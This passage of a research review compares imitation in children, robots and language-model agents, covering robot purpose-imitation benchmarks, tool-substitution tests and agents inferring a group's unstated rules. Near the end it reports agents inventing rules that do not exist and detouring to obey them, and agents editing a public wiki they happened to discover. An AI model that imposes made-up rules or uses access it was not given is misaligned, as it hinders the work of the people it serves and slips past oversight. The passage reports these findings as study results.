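The abstract is also misleading about how well models do on new tasks without fine-tuning. It puts every model below 13%, which is roughly true in simulation, where the best version succeeded 13% of the time. On the real robot, however, two models exceeded that figure. Volunteers judged that XSkill succeeded in 29% of attempts and ACT in 26%, while π0.5 succeeded in only about 4%. The real and simulated figures come from different robots, training data and scoring methods, so they don't show that the real world is easier.

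### Understanding the purpose or handling the object

A robot could fail with a substitute object because it didn't identify the person's goal, didn't recognize how the object could help, or couldn't handle the object. Several details suggest that handling is a large part of the problem.

The written descriptions given to π0.5 stated the purpose of the task, so the model did not have to infer it. Its success still fell from 37% to 28% when the object was of a different kind. Training also covered all four kinds of scene, with equal data for each and only one substitution per task, so a fine-tuned robot had probably already learned from demonstrations what to do with the substitute.

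In simulation, robots did worst with different objects of the same kind, partly because the researchers had also switched which arm had to do the work. Success recovered to 54% with objects of a different kind. Zhou and colleagues explain that simulated robots could often handle these substitutes much as they had handled the training objects, whereas real substitutes differ in weight, shape and grip. This is a good explanation, but it makes the drop on the real robot look more like a problem of physical skill than of understanding purposes.

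Some of the real robot's mistakes could have come from either misunderstanding the task or carrying it out badly. When the task was to put a remote control in a box and the scene had a substitute container, the robot sometimes put the remote in the wrong place, which may mean it had not understood the purpose of the task. It also failed to lift the remote high enough or dropped it too early.

With only one substitution for each task, it is also hard to tell whether a result comes from changing the object's function or from that particular object being awkward to handle. Some substitutions change the movement much more than others. Using a stone as a hammer takes nearly the same movement as using a hammer, while making matcha takes a different movement from steeping a tea bag. Testing several substitutes per task, some easy to handle and some hard, would separate the two effects.

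The models had limited means of finding a purpose. The researchers kept the networks that process videos and words fixed while the models learned to act, to make the comparison fair and practical. In early tests, training those networks as well helped the video models and the language models about equally, so keeping them fixed probably didn't favour either group, but it may have lowered scores overall. ACT, Diffusion Policy and VQ-BeT had to rely on a summary of four frames from each video.

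The models' success depended on the videos. When the researchers replaced the video with one of a similar task in simulation, ACT's success on training tasks fell from 81% to 31%, and XSkill's from 79% to 31%. π0.5, which worked from a description of the video, fell from 73% to 15%. However, a model could show the same drop if it used the video only as a label for which trained task to perform, without representing why anyone would do the task.

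As with the infants, a more direct test would keep the movement the same and change the purpose. For example, a video could show a person pouring water from a teapot into a cup, with earlier events making clear whether the person wants to fill the cup or empty the teapot. In a new scene with a tap and an empty cup, a robot that understood the purpose would turn on the tap only if the person wanted to fill the cup.

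Zhou and colleagues also argue that more data alone is unlikely to teach robots to imitate purposes. Increasing the number of training tasks from 15 to 45 raised the real robot's success with substitute objects from 23% to 36% after fine-tuning, but success in unchanged scenes rose just as much, from 34% to 48%, so the gap did not close. However, 45 tasks is a small number for predicting the effect of much larger collections.

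"The Imitator Game" acknowledges that its nine models were adapted from existing ones and that none was designed to imitate purposes from human video. None of them proposes possible purposes and checks them against the demonstration, as Rational Inverse Reasoning does. The results therefore show how one group of methods performs, and a method designed for the problem might do better.

*MimicFunc* (Tang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for transferring what one tool does to another. From one video of a person using a tool, the method finds the point where the hand holds the tool, the point where the tool does its work, and the tool's centre. It then finds the same points on a new tool and lines them up with the target. A real robot using this method succeeded in 79.5% of attempts with new tools for pouring, cutting, scooping, brushing and pounding, compared with 57.5% for the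 next best method. But the robot also received the task in words, such as using a mug to pour something into a bowl, and the new tools served the same function as the old ones, so it did not have to infer the purpose or find a different way to achieve it.

In *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026), a robot that has learned to pull, scoop or reach with one tool looks for another object that would work in its place. A vision-language model generates ideas, which the system tests in simulation.

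### A teapot instead of a compass

Psychologists have also tested how children and language models choose substitutes for a missing tool. In Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik's *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), one example is drawing a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The ruler is most closely associated with a compass, but the teapot has a round bottom that can be traced. The goal is stated in words, without a demonstration. The study therefore isolates one step that a robot needs after it has understood a purpose, which is to work out how an unfamiliar object could serve that purpose.

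The 42 children, aged three to seven, chose the useful object 85% of the time, and the 30 adults chose it 96% of the time. GPT-4 scored 76%, GPT-3.5 59%, Anthropic's Claude 58% and an older GPT-3 model 9%. When the question was which object goes best with a compass, GPT-4 scored 83%, close to the children's 88% and the adults' 85%. This second task, which Yiu and colleagues call "imitation", tests associations between objects and involves no copying of actions.

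They suggested that learning from large amounts of text might not be enough to discover new uses for tools. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, point out that GPT-4 was closer to the children than the children were to the adults, and nobody concluded from this that children can't find new uses for tools.

Gjerde and colleagues wrote 20 new problems, so that they could not have been in the models' training data, and added a second misleading object to each. People chose the useful object 88% of the time. GPT-4o scored 81%, or 86% when told to assess each object before choosing, which was not reliably different from people. For example, it correctly chose a wig to sweep a floor. With nine objects to choose from, people scored 79% and GPT-4o 71%. In one problem, most people chose a ruler to cut a cucumber into cubes, but the GPT models usually did not. They rejected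 the ruler as not sharp enough, perhaps because they have no physical experience of how little force it takes to cut a cucumber.

These models are now old, and later tests are harder to compare because their tasks differ. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) required models to pick both the right object and the right part of it, such as the tip of a key for opening a sealed box. Ten models, including GPT-5.2, picked the right object 51% of the time on average, but the right object and part only 19% of the time. The test may underestimate them because it accepts only one answer to each problem. GPT-5.2 generated the problems and solutions, so a workable idea counts as a mistake if it differs from GPT-5.2's solution.

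Elmoghany, Li and colleagues (2026) report the newest scores in *ToolDex*. They filmed people doing everyday jobs with ordinary and improvised tools, showed models a scene and asked which tools could do the job. In 80% of cases, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each named the tool the person had used. A model could list several tools and needed only one match, so this score is not directly comparable with the 76% that GPT-4 scored in 2023. GPT-6 Astra was also much better than the others at marking where the tool was.

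Using the tool was harder. Elmoghany and colleagues gave robot hands six jobs, such as stirring coffee with a spatula. Converting a person's movements into robot movements and replaying them worked 14% of the time, and behaviour cloning from the converted movements worked 5% of the time. The best method let the robot adjust its movements through trial and error, and worked 55% of the time. The robots did not have to infer a purpose or choose a tool, so their failures show how hard using a tool can be even when both are already settled.

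## Language-model agents learning a group's arbitrary rules

When a robot puts a remote control in the wrong place, it may have misunderstood the task or handled the object badly. Language models that exchange only text don't handle objects, so it is easier to see what they copy. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2023), in *The SocialAI School*, argued that AI researchers had mostly studied how groups of agents create a culture, and should also study how an agent enters an existing one. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tested this with a debate whose members share their reasoning only with agents that follow a rule the members never state.

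### Forty-eight unstated rules

In each run, the agents debated 50 hard multiple-choice questions. Two members, both run by OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano, knew the rule and followed it. The newcomer was Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. If the newcomer's message followed the rule, the members shared their answers and reasoning, which helped it answer correctly. If not, they replied only "No response." The newcomer mostly watched during the early questions and took part more often later.

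Wynn and colleagues adapted 38 of their 48 rules from a test of how well language models follow instructions. These include using the § symbol, writing exactly three paragraphs and ending with "(end)". The other ten involve invented words, such as starting with "gramblix" or writing "drendal" instead of "and".

None of the rules helps to answer a question. The researchers wanted arbitrary rules partly because human groups enforce them too, as with dress codes, and partly so that a model could not know them from its training. A model could not know the "drendal" rule that way, but some of the other rules require things that language models often write anyway, such as "Great question!" or a numbered step, so a newcomer could follow them without learning anything about the group.

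### Memory and added modules

The simplest newcomer had only a record of its last ten debates. It rarely followed the rule, and its accuracy stayed below 30% even with a Claude Sonnet model.

Part of the problem may be that the record included the newcomer's own refused messages. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small models tend to repeat a software tool call that has just failed, mainly because they copy text already in their input. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that agents with stored records of earlier tasks closely follow the records of similar tasks, including faulty ones. The newcomer's instructions also did not mention a rule. They only told it to find ways to restart the discussion if the others would not engage.

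Wynn and colleagues then added a module, in which a model edits the newcomer's message before the members see it. They tried four designs:

- **Direct Edit** shows the model transcripts of the members talking and asks it to make the message consistent with their patterns.
- **Infer + Edit** first writes down what the rule seems to be, then applies it.
- **Contrastive** also compares the members' messages with the newcomer's refused ones.
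- **Theory of Mind** keeps a record of what each member seems to believe the rule is and how strongly that member enforces it.

With Gemma 4 31B as the module's model, messages followed the rule 69% of the time on average, compared with 36% for Qwen3 8B and 35% for GPT-5 nano. Direct Edit, which tells the model to write like the others without mentioning a rule, was the best design overall, at 61%. Infer + Edit, which asks the model to work out the rule first, reached 63% with Gemma but only 6% with Qwen and 12% with GPT-5 nano, probably because a wrong description of the rule spoils every edit based on it.

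Success also varied with the kind of rule.

| Kind of rule | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Add a symbol, emoji or fixed phrase | Include a check mark | 61% |
| Put an invented word in a fixed place | Begin with "gramblix" | about 45% |
| Use something at least a set number of times | Write "result" at least twice | 42% |
| Control the whole message | Write fewer than 30 words | 32% |
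| Replace a word throughout | Write "drendal" for "and" | 30% |
| Use something an exact number of times | Write "true" exactly twice | 17% |

Some of these failures have little to do with understanding a group. A model can correctly infer that "true" must appear exactly twice and still miscount. With Direct Edit, Qwen followed the rule to begin with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but followed the otherwise identical rule for "zorbax" only 2% of the time. The Contrastive module may also have done worse because its instructions ban special characters, while 16 of the 48 rules require a symbol or an emoji.

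### Copying the members' habits

In the next experiment, individual members also had habits that the group did not enforce. For example, the rule might be to include a smiley face, while one member wrote in lower case and another used exclamation marks everywhere. The newcomer could ignore these habits and still get a full reply.

The newcomers copied the members' habits along with the rule, and those that followed the rule best also copied the habits most often. Many copied habits more often than they followed the rule. Habits were copied somewhat less with the Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which use the members' refusals, than with the other modules.

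Comparing the two rates makes the copying look worse than it is, because a message counted as copying if it reproduced any one of the habits. A newcomer that reproduced each thing it saw half the time, independently, would follow the rule in 50% of its messages but copy at least one of three habits in 88%.

Some modules' written descriptions presented habits as rules, so careless editing does not fully explain the problem. In one debate, the rule was to include a lightning bolt, and the members' habits included a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The Theory of Mind module listed all four as required in every message and made up a purpose for each, such as using the star for secondary points. In another debate, the Contrastive module named only "velmish", which was a habit, and missed the rule. Modules that described the rule more accurately did not copy fewer habits.

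The newcomers had evidence that could have helped them tell the rule from a habit, since every member follows the rule but a habit belongs to one member. But Direct Edit is instructed to be consistent with the patterns in the transcripts, so it was following its instructions when it copied a habit. The Theory of Mind module is instructed to find what all the members' messages have in common, but it receives those messages without the speakers' names, which makes it harder to notice that a habit belongs to one member.

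A refusal applies to a whole message, so it is less informative than a reply to a message that follows the rule but leaves out a habit. A newcomer that always includes everything never gets such a reply, and so has the same problem as a child who never skips a useless step. To learn which parts matter, the newcomer would have to try leaving some out, as in de Haan and colleagues' remedy for causal confusion. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future systems should assess whether the group would have refused a message without a particular behaviour.

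### A 200-word limit

Adding a star to a message takes almost no effort, while a refusal deprives the newcomer of the group's help. So copying everything is reasonable if there is even a small chance that the star matters, just as it can be reasonable for a child to copy every action on a puzzle box. A better test of selectivity is whether agents stop copying when it takes a lot of effort.

Wynn and colleagues limited the newcomer to 200 words and told both the newcomer and the module about the limit. They gave the members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet (which alone takes about 100 words), listing at least 12 numbered steps or writing an alliterative sentence for every letter of the alphabet.

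Accuracy and rule-following fell steeply with nearly every combination of module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, previously the best model, both fell by more than half in every module. The researchers conclude that the agents kept copying the habits and had too few words left for the rule and the question.

This is plausible, but the fall is only indirect evidence of copying. The two measures are also not independent, since a newcomer that breaks the rule loses the members' help and so answers fewer questions correctly. Rule-following could also have fallen without any copying, because the members' messages were now full of sonnets and timelines and the module had to find the rule in much more irrelevant text.

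The limit could also have caused some of the damage, for example by cutting off a message before a required ending. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the newcomers' ordinary instructions already asked for fewer than 200 words, although a request is easier to exceed than a strict limit. Running the test with the limit but without the habits that take many words would show how much the limit matters, and counting the sonnets would show whether the newcomers kept copying.

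*From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) used a different task and controlled for running out of space. Ten agents repeatedly chose among 25 options with unknown payoffs. Before choosing, an agent could look at another agent's last choice and its payoff, but looking and choosing used the same budget of 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text). With three models, agents that could look at others earned 30% to 52% less per token than agents that couldn't, although only the largest difference was statistically reliable.

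Some agents did run out of tokens. Those run by Qwen3-14B completed a choice in 81% of rounds when they could look at others and 98% when they couldn't. But reserving half the token budget for the choice did not close the gap. The agents that could look at others also explored too few options, so the budget was only part of the problem. Wynn and colleagues could similarly try reserving part of the 200 words for the rule and the answer.

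### How far the comparison with children goes

Wynn and colleagues contrast their agents with the children in Keupp's experiment, who copied useless steps less when the steps had a material cost. Wynn and colleagues did not test children, and their task gives a learner less evidence about which steps are useless. A child can often see at least part of how a box works, and so has some reason to think a step is useless. A learner cannot tell from a star or a sonnet that it is optional, because the real rules are just as arbitrary.

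A child also decides alone whether a step is worth the effort, whereas in the debate one model writes the message and another edits it. The editing model may have been told to apply a description that presents the habits as requirements. If so, it has little reason to consider whether a habit is worth 100 words.

The researchers also say that children copy useless steps because they take them to be norms, but this is only one of several explanations. People could join the same debates, which would allow a direct comparison with the agents. Without that comparison, nobody knows how often a person would identify the rule from 50 questions and a series of unexplained refusals.

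### Stronger models in a simulated café

Wynn and colleagues argue that the problem is not just a matter of scale. But they report average results with modules only for Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 nano. None of these is among the strongest models, and Gemma followed the rules almost twice as often as the other two.

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 50 other arbitrary rules. The model is a newcomer in a simulated café with scripted characters, and has a task such as taking a seat and then leaving. The rule might be to leave by the left door, to move only on even-numbered turns or to queue in a zigzag. A red X immediately marks anyone who breaks it. This feedback is much clearer than "No response", because it points to a particular move. After 200 turns, the model has to complete new tasks without breaking the rule.

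Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55% of these tests, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its success rose to 91%, so it failed mostly because it had not found the rule. People reached 88%, but this figure uses the best performance on each rule, so a typical person would probably do worse.

The models learned mainly from their own penalties and very little from watching others. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol treated keeping its distance from characters in other groups as a rule. It then saw other characters make 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without a penalty, but dropped the rule only after it was penalised itself.

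Li and colleagues also tested the effect of unenforced habits. They took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the scripted characters an extra habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time with six of the rules, and never mistook the habit for the rule. It did worse with the other two, which forbade using a particular door. In one of these cases, it took the pauses as a sign that the characters were queueing and giving way to each other.

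This suggests that a stronger model with clearer feedback can separate a rule from a habit better than Wynn's newcomers did. But the researchers chose rules that the model was already good at. They also measured whether the habit interfered with following the rule, and a model could follow the rule perfectly while also copying the habit.

Even the strongest models inferred rules that didn't exist. Claude Opus 5, the most successful, often listed four or more rules when there was only one, and 43% of those it listed had no basis in the real rule. The scoring favored caution, because an agent lost 20 points for breaking a rule and only 0.1 for each step. A ten-step detour was therefore worth taking if there was more than a 5% chance that an imagined rule was real.

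### Copying in other groups and prompts

Agents also copy each other outside experiments designed to test for copying. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) studied agents that had discovered they could edit a public wiki. The agents chose pages, usernames and wording roughly in proportion to how common each was among those they could see. If a fifth of the most recent names contained the word "Scout", about a fifth of the newcomers used it too. A simple model of copying that ignored usefulness reproduced most of these patterns. The copying can still be useful, because agents that share a vocabulary can understand each other's notes.

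A benefit is harder to see in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026). Sixteen agents searched a grid for high payoffs, and each could see what three neighbours had chosen and earned. Their only objective was to earn more, but whether they copied a neighbour depended only weakly on how much that neighbour had earned.

Language models differ a good deal in how readily they copy. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models prompts in which a nearby example suggested one answer and a rule suggested another. About a third of the models preferred the copied answer. Most of the rest preferred the answer that followed the rule, and these models tended to be more accurate. The prompts contained what a model needed to work out the answer, whereas Wynn's newcomers also had to discover which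 behaviours the group enforced.
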